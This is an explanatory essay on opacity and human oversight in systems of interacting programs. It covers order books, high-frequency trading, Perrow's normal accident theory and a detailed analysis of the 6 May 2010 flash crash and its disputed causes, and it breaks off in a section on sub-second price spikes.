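# Opacity in distributed computational systems: automated trading, connected devices and the limits of human oversight

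## What opacity means in systems made of many programs

A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot explain what it did or predict what it will do next. A single program can be opaque to its owners, and so, for different reasons, can a group of programs with different owners that all act on the same thing, such as a share price or the load on a power grid. Such groups can show emergent behaviour, which arises from how the programs interact and which nobody designed any of them to produce. On 6 May 2010, roughly a trillion dollars of US share value disappeared within minutes before prices rebounded. In *Cultures of High-frequency Trading*, Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016) found that commentators still disagreed about the cause.

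### The order book

An electronic exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the waiting offers to buy and sell, called resting orders, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. Suppose the best resting offer to buy a share is $9.99 and the best offer to sell is $10.01. Nothing trades until somebody accepts one of those prices. When an order arrives to sell at whatever price is available, the exchange's software matches it with the highest-priced buyer first, then the next highest, and so on until the order is complete.

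The table below shows the buy orders in an invented order book, with and without market makers. A market maker is a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices, here two cents a share.

| Price a buyer offers | Shares wanted, market makers present | Shares wanted, market makers gone |
|---|---|---|
| $9.99 | 300 | 100 |
| $9.98 | 400 | 0 |
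| $9.97 | 500 | 0 |
| $9.95 | 600 | 100 |
| $9.80 | 200 | 200 |
| $9.50 | 300 | 300 |
| $9.00 | 400 | 400 |

Somebody now sells 1,000 shares. With the market makers present, 300 sell at $9.99, 400 at $9.98 and 300 at $9.97. The seller gets $9.98 on average, and the best remaining offer to buy is two cents lower than before. With the market makers gone, the same order uses up all the offers at the four highest remaining prices and most of those at the fifth. The seller gets about $9.50 on average, and the best remaining offer is $9.00, a fall of almost 10 per cent. The company is the same in both cases, but the market has less liquidity in the second, which means people can buy or sell fewer shares quickly without moving the price much.

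Market makers leave because they lose money if the price moves against them while they hold shares, and their programs rely on statistical models of how prices usually move. *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra, 2012) reports interviews with fourteen senior people in the industry, conducted in late 2011 for a British government project. One of them said that when the price moves by two or three per cent for a reason outside the model, confidence in the forecast drops and his firm's program sells what it holds. "When you don't know, you stay out," he said. Late or unreliable price data has the same effect.

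This can produce a feedback loop, in which an outcome strengthens or weakens its own cause. A falling price drives out traders whose resting orders were slowing the fall, fewer orders remain in the book, and the next sale of the same size pushes the price down further. Every firm involved may be acting prudently. But a falling price doesn't have to drive firms out. Another interviewee said that his firm welcomed volatility because it brought more trading. How far the price falls therefore depends partly on which firms are in the market that day and what settings they have chosen, and no participant has that information about the others.

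### Executing a large order and trading on speed

In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of orders. The term covers two activities that readers need to distinguish to understand the cases.

An execution algorithm carries out a trading decision that has already been made. If a pension fund sent the exchange a single order to sell two million shares, it would suffer the effect shown in the table, so its program splits the sale into small orders and spreads them over hours. In one firm that Beunza and colleagues describe, one model produces the decision (buy 10,000 shares) and separate software works out how to buy them at the lowest cost.

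High-frequency trading (HFT) is algorithmic trading that relies on very fast reactions, large volumes and small positions held for short periods. Some HFT firms act as market makers, while others look for small price differences between places. Lange and colleagues give the example of US Treasury bonds and the related futures contract in Chicago, where a price change in New York takes about 13 milliseconds to show up. A firm with a good enough connection reacts in about 8 milliseconds and takes a small profit each time.

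The people who run an execution algorithm may know little about it. Larger firms sell their algorithms to smaller brokers, and Beunza and colleagues thought this could be dangerous because the buyer gets the code without the experience that went into it. One interviewee had asked a fund's head of trading about her slippage, the gap between the expected and actual cost of a trade. She said zero, then asked whether one hundredth of a per cent sounded reasonable. This is a single anecdote from someone who thought his own firm was cleverer, but it shows how a person can be in charge of a trading program and have only a loose idea of its effects.

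Whether HFT makes markets more or less liquid has long been disputed. Lange and colleagues report one argument that it makes them more liquid, which is that the average number of trades per day rose from 6 million in 2009 to 18 million in 2015, so somebody is always there to take the other side. This inference is weak because a count of trades measures activity, and a market can be very active while its order book is thin, as in the right-hand column of the table.

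New rules in the United States in 2005 and in the European Union in 2007 opened the old exchanges to competition, so a share now trades on several venues, each with its own order book. People could not compare all those prices efficiently by hand, as Lange and colleagues note, so firms wrote programs that do this and link the order books.

### Sensors, rules and actuators

A connected thermostat has a sensor that measures the temperature of a room, a rule that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off at 22, and an actuator, the switch that starts and stops the boiler. In many products the rule runs in a cloud service, on computers that the manufacturer owns or rents elsewhere. The sensor sends its reading there over the internet, and a command comes back to the switch. If the connection drops or the manufacturer's computers fail, the switch may receive no commands even though every device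 in the house works, and the householder sees only a cold radiator.

Now suppose the householder buys a motorised window from another company, with a rule that opens it at 21 degrees and closes it at 18. On a cold day the heating comes on, the room warms to 21 and the window opens. The room cools to 18 with the boiler still running, the window closes, and the room warms again. It never reaches 22, so the boiler never stops. Neither product is faulty, and they exchange no messages. They interact through the room's temperature, which both products measure and change, much as trading programs interact through a price.

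Anyone who sees both rules can work out the problem in a minute, but nobody can do this for several hundred rules written by companies that don't publish them and revise them when they like.

### Secrecy, complexity and interaction

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about spam filters, credit scores and other programs that classify people and things, Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. Companies and states deliberately keep some programs secret. People without technical training cannot understand some programs. Some are opaque because of the characteristics of machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data, and the scale at which people apply it.

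The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A court order or a regulator can force an owner to disclose a secret program, and a trained reader can understand code that a layperson can't. Neither remedy helps much with a large neural network, whose owner can print out every number in it and still not know what the numbers represent. The philosopher Paul Humphreys later called this representational opacity. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains the worry that the network's internal representations may not correspond to any concept people have words for.

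Secrecy in trading can also extend to colleagues within a firm. At one firm in the interviews, each researcher knew only the models he had written, so that nobody who left could copy the business. One or two people could see all the models. Beunza and colleagues suspected that dividing knowledge this way makes it harder for anyone to see which parts of the market depend closely on each other.

Burrell's examples are mostly single mechanisms. A market or a houseful of devices adds a source of opacity that doesn't need secret code or machine learning: components that anyone could read, whose joint behaviour nobody can foresee. Humphreys's earlier work on computer simulation gets closer to this. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of the epistemically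 relevant elements of the process, that is, the ones that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the sort of creature he or she is. A simulation that performs billions of steps is essentially opaque to every human being, including its programmer. (The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats Burrell's machine-learning form as a variant of this idea, and complains that she never defines opacity itself.)

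Humphreys's main illustration was the agent-based simulation, in which a programmer writes rules for many simple agents and lets them interact. Often, patterns in the whole appear only when somebody runs the program, and the researcher may need new terms to describe them. He also insisted that code becomes a simulation only when it runs. A market full of trading programs is similar. An inspector who had read every firm's code would still have to run it all together, with the day's orders arriving at the right moments, to find out what happens. A scientist can change one rule and run a simulation again, but someone investigating a market crash cannot repeat it.

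It is difficult to say what counts as a relevant element in Humphreys's definition, as Beisbart (2021) stresses in *Opacity thought through*. If the elements are large, such as the state of the system at each minute, a person can know them all and the process isn't opaque. If they are tiny, such as single additions, it is doubtful that anyone needs to know each one. Beisbart suggests instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

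Beisbart's version fits the market cases better. An investigator with a complete log could check that the exchange matched every order correctly and still not know why the price fell by 10 per cent. This version also makes opacity a matter of degree, so one incident can be more opaque than another, and the same incident can be less opaque a year later than on the day it happened.

### Perrow's normal accidents, and the case against them

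The sociologist Charles Perrow had studied the same problem in industrial disasters. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The encyclopaedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains his theory in terms of two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not anticipate; the opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line. A system is tightly coupled if one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can intervene. According to the patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it has started.

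A system can have one of these properties without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so a failure may be unstoppable but fully understandable. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can always find another teacher or postpone a decision. Perrow was concerned with systems that have both properties. He argued that in these systems small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that defeats the safeguards and baffles the operators, and that the combined failure will spread before the operators work it out. He called the result a system accident, and considered it "normal" because it is an inescapable part of such a system, however rare.

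Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one failure alone, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the reactor core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

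The entry names global financial markets and software failures among the newer candidates for this kind of accident. Traders sometimes describe their business in similar terms. "Any point that fails takes the whole system down," one told Beunza and colleagues, listing the exchange's matching software, its gateways and its routers. But another said that some outside system his firm depended on failed several times a month, and firms mostly coped by phoning each other. So the equipment may be more loosely coupled than it looks on a diagram. Prices are more tightly coupled, because a sell order can go through a thin order book in far less time than a phone call takes.

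The main objection to Perrow is that accidents of this type turn out to have ordinary, preventable causes. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, applied this objection to Perrow's own best example, arguing that management failures involving the communication of information readily explain Three Mile Island. The encyclopaedia entry gives this argument some indirect support, since if three of the four failures had happened before, somebody could have passed on a warning. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins adds that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are too vague to settle which ones. The entry broadly supports the first point, classing the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as clearly avoidable, the result of large mistakes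 by designers, managers and workers.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but not his fatalism. Perrow saw that backup devices add complexity and can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But Dulac and colleagues point out that backups are only one way to make a system safer. Engineers can also simplify it or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues also observe that an accident doesn't require anything to fail, because working components can interact in unsafe ways, as the heating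 and the window did.

Hopkins seems right that "inevitable" is too strong, and an investigation that assumes an accident was inevitable is likely to miss the manager who ignored a warning. Still, hindsight makes causes look more ordinary than they were. The entry describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that US safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before a gas release. They came back afterwards and called it an accident waiting to happen. Perrow's description of the conditions under which people cannot follow an accident as it happens still holds, even when the cause is ordinary and preventable.

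### Noticing, understanding and stopping in time

Human oversight is the ability of responsible people to notice, understand and stop what an automated system is doing in time to matter. People can do one of these without the others. One trader told Beunza and colleagues that he learned of the 2010 crash because colleagues shouted and chat messages flooded his screen. He noticed quickly enough, but said that on his own he would have blamed a typing error and expected prices to recover. Another interviewee described an exchange whose status page crashed during outages because everyone went to look at it at once. A third was ringing round about a data problem when his call led one firm to discover that someone there had accidentally switched off an automatic protection across all its markets.

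Stopping the programs can also cause problems. One firm called its traders "anti-traders" because the programs did the trading and the staff's job was to wind down positions when something looked wrong. This is sensible for a single firm, but when many firms do it in the same minute, buy orders in the order book give way to sell orders, and the safeguard adds to the feedback loop.

People can also oversee a system in two different ways. In what Lange and colleagues call electronic "hand" trading, a person clicks a mouse for each order and so approves every action before it takes effect. With a fully automated program, a person chooses the settings beforehand, then supervises the running system and responds to events that have already begun. Approving each order is impractical at thousands of orders a minute. It also gives limited protection, because a crash can result from a combination of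 orders that each look reasonable on their own.

Perrow saw a related dilemma in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires a central authority that can act immediately, but complex interactions require decisions by the people nearest the trouble, who are most likely to understand it. This split is awkward in a market because an exchange can see every order in its own book but not the reasons behind them, while a firm knows its own reasons but not what other firms are about to do.

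Comparing the cases requires asking the same questions about each: what triggered the event, what amplified it, what the operators could see at the time, what stopped it, and how much anyone could explain afterwards. The first two questions need separate answers. In the invented order book, selling 1,000 shares costs two cents when the market makers are present and 99 cents when they have gone. The sale is the trigger and their absence is the amplifier, and people could argue indefinitely over which "really" caused the fall.

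Explanations made after an event are the hardest to judge. Currie and Seddon (2017), in *The regulatory, technology and market 'dark arts trilogy' of high frequency trading*, drew on interviews with traders, computer experts and regulators. They concluded that high-frequency trading is implicated in market events, but that isolating a cause among interconnected programs is very difficult and correlation is not enough to establish one. The encyclopaedia entry on normal accidents describes the mistake of blaming conditions A and B because investigators found them at the scene, without checking plants that had both but no accident. For a market crash, the equivalent check is to look for other days with the same large order and the same fast traders when prices stayed stable.

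## The crash of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a very fast price fall that largely reverses within minutes. The best-documented one began in a futures market. The value of a share-index future follows the index up to a fixed date, so an investor who owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling futures. If the shares fall, the gain on the futures offsets some of the loss. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and in May 2010 one contract was worth about $55,000. Changes of opinion about US shares in general tend to affect the E-mini price first.

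The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures in the US, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash together. Their staff published preliminary findings within two weeks. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that by then the SEC had collected data on over 19 billion traded shares, and the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities on every exchange at every millisecond. The CFTC and SEC published the final version, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 30 September, and it is the standard account of the day.

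### From 2:32 to 3:08 in the afternoon

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debt crisis, and liquidity had been thinning for hours. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The regulators' staff did not name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) and other media identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. No trader had changed its position in the E-mini by so much in a single day that year.

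The program was an execution algorithm. Each minute, it was programmed to target sales equal to 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, without regard to the price or how long the sale was taking.

HFT firms and other short-term traders bought many of the first contracts, as did investors who wanted to hold them and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. By 2:41 the HFT firms together had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, which was close to their largest net holding on any day that week. Over the next three minutes they sold about 2,000 of these. In the process they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume, because they mostly traded with each other and with other fast traders.

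This became extreme just before the bottom. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, HFT firms traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The staff compared the trading to a game of hot potato. The selling program treated the high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts.

By 2:45:28 resting buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 and a half minutes, and at that average rate it could have used up the remaining buy orders in about 24 seconds. The E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent since 2:32.

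Then the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard, called Stop Logic, guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. One sale can push the price down to the level that activates the next. If a chain would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent, the software stops matching orders. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarts with an auction like the one that opens each day.

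Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back and so with the recovery. The timing fits, but the price might have recovered anyway, since no news explained such a large drop. The five-second pause was hardly long enough for a person to read a screen and form a view, so most of the new orders presumably came from programs, and the safeguard worked without anyone having to understand what was going on.

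The pause applied only to the E-mini. By this time arbitrageurs had carried the fall into shares by buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares, or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 and trades like a share. Many firms that normally traded shares had programs that stopped when prices moved beyond set limits, and staff had to decide whether the prices on their screens were real before restarting the programs. In the meantime, some firms offered worse prices and others left the market.

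Individual shares therefore kept falling while the E-mini was recovering. Private investors' stop orders added to the selling, and some orders ran through the whole order book until they reached stub quotes, the absurd prices, such as one cent, posted by market makers who had to display a price but did not want to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were almost back to their earlier levels. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades that evening.

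Nobody could see all of this as it happened. The E-mini's public order book showed orders within ten price steps on either side of the last trade, but not who had placed them. According to CME Group, other traders did not know the total size of the mutual fund's order. They could see heavy selling but could not tell whether it came from one investor with a fixed amount to sell or from many investors who had learned bad news.

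### How the selling rule could feed itself

The program based the amount it sold on total trading volume. That volume included its own sales and every resale of the contracts it had sold, which could create a feedback loop in which its own sales led it to sell more.

As an invented illustration, suppose that traders with no connection to the program exchange B contracts a minute. The program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, V. Each contract it sells trades k times in all within the minute: once when the program sells it, and then k − 1 more times as other firms pass it on. The next minute's volume is

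V(next) = B + 0.09kV

If the first buyers keep what they buy, k is 1 and the program adds about a tenth to normal volume. If k is larger but still below 1/0.09, or about 11, volume rises and then levels off at B/(1 − 0.09k). Above that threshold, volume keeps growing and the program keeps selling faster until it has nothing left to sell.

The table works this through for a market with a normal volume of 10,000 contracts a minute and a program with 75,000 to sell.

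| Times each contract trades (k) | Market volume in the fifth minute | Time the program takes to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 18,031 | 47 minutes |
| 10 | 46,856 | 16 minutes |
| 15 | 144,384 | 8 minutes |

The selling program is the same in every row. The rows differ only in what other people do with the contracts after buying them, which the people who chose the 9 per cent rule could not control. The rule is sensible in a market where volume is a fair guide to liquidity, and it is also sensible for a firm to resell quickly to limit its risk.

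The table illustrates a mechanism and does not reconstruct the events of 6 May. Nobody has published a measurement of k for that afternoon, and k would have changed from minute to minute. It can't be calculated from the 27,000 contracts that HFT firms traded in 14 seconds, because most of those had nothing to do with the mutual fund. The table also leaves out prices. The joint report does support the basic mechanism, since the staff found that the program sold faster as volume rose, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed what the program had already sold.

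### What the trading accounts show about HFT

Many people blamed the fast traders straight away. In a survey that June, over 80 per cent of US retail financial advisers said that "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" had been a primary contributor. Kirilenko, Kyle and two colleagues (2017) tested this claim in *The Flash Crash*, using the CFTC's confidential audit trail of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. For each trade, it gave the accounts on both sides, the price, the quantity, the time to the second, and which side had accepted an order already in the book.

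There is no official list of HFT firms in this market, so the researchers identified them by behaviour. Using data from 3 to 5 May, they selected accounts that traded at least 10 contracts on one of the days, had end-of-day positions averaging no more than 5 per cent of their trading volume, and stayed close to those positions minute by minute. These criteria pick out traders who buy and sell all day without accumulating much. The researchers classed the 16 most active accounts as HFTs, because there was a large gap in activity between the sixteenth and the seventeenth, and the rest as market makers. Accounts kept these labels on 6 May however they traded that day, so that the researchers could see whether their behaviour had changed.

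They sorted the remaining accounts by their daily trading. Fundamental buyers and sellers ended the day with a position equal to at least 15 per cent of their trading volume, as a long-term investor might. Small traders traded fewer than 10 contracts. Opportunistic traders were everyone else, including many arbitrageurs.

| Group | Accounts, 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
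|---|---|---|---|
| HFT | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The 16 accounts in the HFT group, out of 15,422 in total, did more than a quarter of the trading on the day of the crash, but they could not have absorbed the mutual fund's sale. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. While prices were falling, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Opportunistic traders bought most of the difference, probably because they could reduce their risk by selling shares at the same time.

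Kirilenko and colleagues' main test was a regression, which estimates how one quantity moves with others. They related the change in a group's holdings each second to the change in its holdings in the previous second, the amount it already held, the current price change, and the price changes in each of the previous 20 seconds. On the three ordinary days, the HFT group traded in the direction of the price, buying about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick (the smallest possible step) than in a second when it didn't move. Market makers traded against the price, selling about 14 more. Both groups also tended to return to holding nothing. HFT firms reduced their holdings by about half a per cent each second, which on its own would halve a position in about 140 seconds.

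The researchers then asked whether these relationships changed during the crash. While prices were falling, the relationships for HFT firms stayed largely the same. Only one of the estimated differences, for the price change four seconds earlier, was statistically significant. The market makers' relationships did change. After the pause, HFT firms started to sell slightly as prices rose, so the finding of little change for these firms applies mainly to the fall.

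This is good evidence against the idea that HFT programs malfunctioned or reacted abnormally, but it isn't conclusive. The regression accounts for only about 2 per cent of the second-to-second variation in HFT holdings, and the fall lasted only about 800 seconds, which is too short to estimate a change precisely. The response to the current price change, normally 31 contracts per tick, is estimated to have grown by about one, with a margin of error of about 14 either way, so a moderate change in behaviour could have gone undetected.

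Firms can also make a crash worse by behaving as they always do. The researchers looked at the last 100 contracts traded at each price before the price fell. On the ordinary days, HFT firms made 55 per cent of the sales that used up these last waiting offers to buy, compared with 34 per cent of all sales to waiting buyers. Once the price had fallen, their share was only 15 per cent. They were selling just before the price fell, often to slower market makers, who were left with contracts worth less than they had just paid. The pattern was weaker on 6 May, when HFT firms made 39 per cent of the last sales before a price fall, compared with 26 per cent overall.

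On a calm day this brings forward a small price move by a few milliseconds. When many investors are selling at once, it speeds up a fall already under way, and the extra volatility gives HFT firms more reason to act fast. It also makes trading more costly for market makers, who may respond by holding less. Kirilenko and colleagues argued this in a 2014 draft and concluded, much as they had in a 2011 draft, that HFT firms "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". They could not estimate how much HFT raised the market makers' costs, because by then the CFTC had cut off academics' access to the data.

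The article published in the *Journal of Finance* is more cautious than the drafts and omits their sentence about HFT contributing to the crash. It keeps the finding that HFT behaviour did not change as prices fell, and reports that HFT firms sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause while prices dropped further. The drafts' conclusion still seems reasonable, since selling ahead of a falling price must add something to the fall, but it is unknown how much of the 5.1 per cent decline this selling caused.

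### The exchange's defence of the seller

CME Group replied to the joint report the day after it was published. It described the sale as a legitimate hedge, which a program had carried out in small pieces while adapting to market conditions, and argued that the sale was too small to have caused the crash. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume during the roughly 20 minutes the sale took. In the steepest part of the fall, the three and a half minutes before the bottom, the mutual fund made less than 5 per cent of all sales. CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but nobody seems to have challenged these figures.

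These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so its share of the current minute's volume is below 9 per cent whenever volume is rising. In the bottom row of the illustration above, where the program causes all the growth in trading, it makes only about 6 per cent of the sales in the fifth minute. A share below 5 per cent would mean that volume was growing by more than 80 per cent a minute or that the program was falling behind its target. Besides, 1.3 per cent of volume can be a lot if most of the other 98.7 per cent consists of the same firms buying and selling to each other, because the price depends on how many people want to buy and keep the contracts.

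CME Group's best point is that more than half of the mutual fund's contracts were sold while prices were rising. This is consistent with the joint report, in which 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts had been sold by the time of the pause. Heavy selling alone therefore did not determine which way the price went, and the big difference after 2:45:33 was that buyers had returned. This fits an explanation in which the sale triggered the fall and the loss of buyers amplified it, but not one in which the program simply pushed the price down.

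People have disagreed even about what kind of orders the program sent. Nanex, a market data company, claimed that the program never sent orders that would execute immediately and only added offers to the book for others to accept. If so, it is harder to see how the program could have been chasing the price down. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two economists who studied the mutual fund's own trades, found that about half of its orders were the kind that execute immediately.

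### A market split between many venues

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen argued instead that the buyers disappeared because arbitrage between markets had broken down. Normally, somebody selling E-minis in Chicago can also reach buyers in New York, because arbitrageurs buy the E-minis and sell SPY or the underlying shares. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in Chicago, and a sale that a connected market would have absorbed becomes very expensive.

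Their evidence is the order of events. Just before the crash, the prices of the same shares stopped matching across different exchanges, and the shares whose prices separated first were also the first to crash, as they explained for general readers in INSEAD Knowledge. This is "suggestive", as they put it. But a firm might stop arbitraging because it sees trouble coming, in which case the separation would be an early symptom and not a cause.

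This account and the joint report, in which arbitrage spread the fall to shares, can both be right if arbitrage carried the selling into shares for the first several minutes and then failed when firms no longer trusted the prices. But they suggest different remedies. If the main problem was that trouble spread too easily between markets, loosening the connections would help, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation implies that the connections need to hold up better under stress.

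### Toxic order flow

Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011), David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara called orders toxic when they expose market makers to such losses, and argued that toxicity had been building for hours before the crash. On this view, the market makers had good reason to leave the market, and the mutual fund's program happened to start as they were leaving.

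Easley and his co-authors call their measure VPIN. It divides the day's trading into buckets with equal numbers of contracts, estimates how many contracts in each bucket came from eager buyers and how many from eager sellers, and takes the difference as a share of the bucket. In a bucket of 10,000 contracts, 6,000 buys and 4,000 sells give 0.2, while 9,000 buys and 1,000 sells give 0.8. VPIN is the average over recent buckets. A high value means that trading has been one-sided, which may be because some traders have information that others lack. Easley and his co-authors found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash and proposed that regulators use VPIN as a warning.

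Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko (2014) disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They found that VPIN reached its record high after the crash, not before it, and that it predicts volatility mainly because it rises mechanically when trading speeds up. They also disputed how Easley and his co-authors told buys from sells. Easley and his co-authors inferred them from price changes over a block of trades, so a large price move almost automatically makes the trading look one-sided. They published a rejoinder, and the dispute remains unresolved. The criticism greatly weakens VPIN as an explanation of 6 May. Few people doubt that market makers were getting nervous during the afternoon, as the thinning order book already showed, but it is unclear that VPIN adds anything to that evidence.

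### Late prices

Nanex also drew attention to delays in price data. On 6 May the public feeds that combine quotes from all US share exchanges ran late for some shares on the New York Stock Exchange. A firm that compared a late price with a current one would have seen a price difference that didn't exist. Its program might have traded on the difference, or a built-in check might have shut it down.

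CFTC and SEC staff accepted that late data would have influenced firms that relied on the public feeds. But from their own analysis and interviews with the firms that withdrew, they concluded that the delays did not cause the extreme price moves. Firms gave many different reasons for withdrawing. Late data also does little to explain the fall in the E-mini, which trades in one place with one order book and had already fallen steeply before the worst trades in individual shares. It may well help to explain why the share crash was so deep and why it outlasted the futures crash.

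### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the US government accused Navinder Sarao of contributing to it. Sarao traded E-minis on his own account from his parents' house in west London. He used spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. A large block of sell orders slightly above the current price makes it look as if many people want to sell. Other traders' programs respond by lowering their prices, and the spoofer profits from the fall. According to the government, Sarao had up to about $200 million of such orders in the order book on 6 May. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

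It is not very surprising that Navinder Sarao had gone unmentioned for so long. Spoof orders are designed not to execute, and the audit trail that Kirilenko and colleagues used recorded only orders that did. Investigators looking for spoof orders need the record of orders placed and cancelled, which is far larger.

His guilt does not establish that he caused the crash. He used the same technique on many other days without a similar crash, and by the government's own account he cancelled the last of these orders at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Researchers who later reconstructed the entire order book at millisecond resolution thought it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, though they also warned that any claim about its causes needs serious caveats. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that several hours of fake selling pressure could have made other traders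 more cautious and so left fewer buyers in the book at 2:32, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure this effect.

### How much is still in dispute

The sequence of events in the E-mini is largely undisputed. The mutual fund sold, HFT firms bought a little and passed it on, buyers ran out, the exchange paused trading and the price recovered. People disagree about how much each of these mattered, and in particular whether the crash would have happened without the mutual fund's sale. Traders doubted from the start that the sale was the cause, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* quoted several of them. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton took the report to mean that there was "no one culprit".

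According to the joint report, the same mutual fund had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using a mixture of human traders and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, and there was no crash. This suggests that an order of that size was not enough on its own to cause a crash and that the selling rule mattered. But the markets were probably calmer then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selling rule.

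Economic theory gives some further support to the view that the sale triggered the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues drew on a model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang in which market makers limit the risk they take on because being constantly available costs them money. A large enough sale then overwhelms them, and the price has to drop a long way before anyone else will buy, even without bad news. This closely resembles the situation on 6 May, when HFT firms and market makers, who never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, faced a shortfall of almost 34,000. But the model would apply equally well to a sudden wave of selling by many investors, and the mutual fund was one of 1,276 fundamental sellers that day.

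The two main sources are also less independent than they appear. The regulators' staff based part of their account of the E-mini on the first version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, so the agreement between them shouldn't count as two separate confirmations. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in the 2014 draft that they had checked their results repeatedly, but that other researchers would probably never be able to verify them because the data are confidential.

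## Price spikes shorter than human reaction time

The E-mini fell for about 13 minutes on 6 May 2010, long enough for traders to look at their screens and discuss what they saw. After the crash, the market data company Nanex searched share prices for smaller versions of it and found thousands that were over within 1.5 seconds. The physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors, one of whom worked at Nanex, thought these events marked a boundary at about one second, below which machines set prices alone rather than together with people.

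### Ten moves in the same direction

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues studied share prices recorded to the millisecond between 2006 and 2011. They counted an event whenever a share's price moved at least ten times in one direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8 per cent in total, all in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or roughly 14 per trading day. Researchers now call them ultrafast extreme events or mini flash crashes, although about half are rises. *Scientific Reports* published a later version of the work in 2013.

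The table applies the definition to two invented runs of trades, each lasting 300 milliseconds.

| Successive prices ($) | Total fall | Longest unbroken run of falls | Counts as an event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.00, 39.97, 39.93, 39.90, 39.86, 39.83, 39.79, 39.76, 39.72, 39.69, 39.65 | 0.9% | 10 | Yes |
| 40.00, 39.96, 39.92, 39.88, 39.84, 39.80, 39.81, 39.75, 39.70, 39.64, 39.58, 39.52 | 1.2% | 5 | No |

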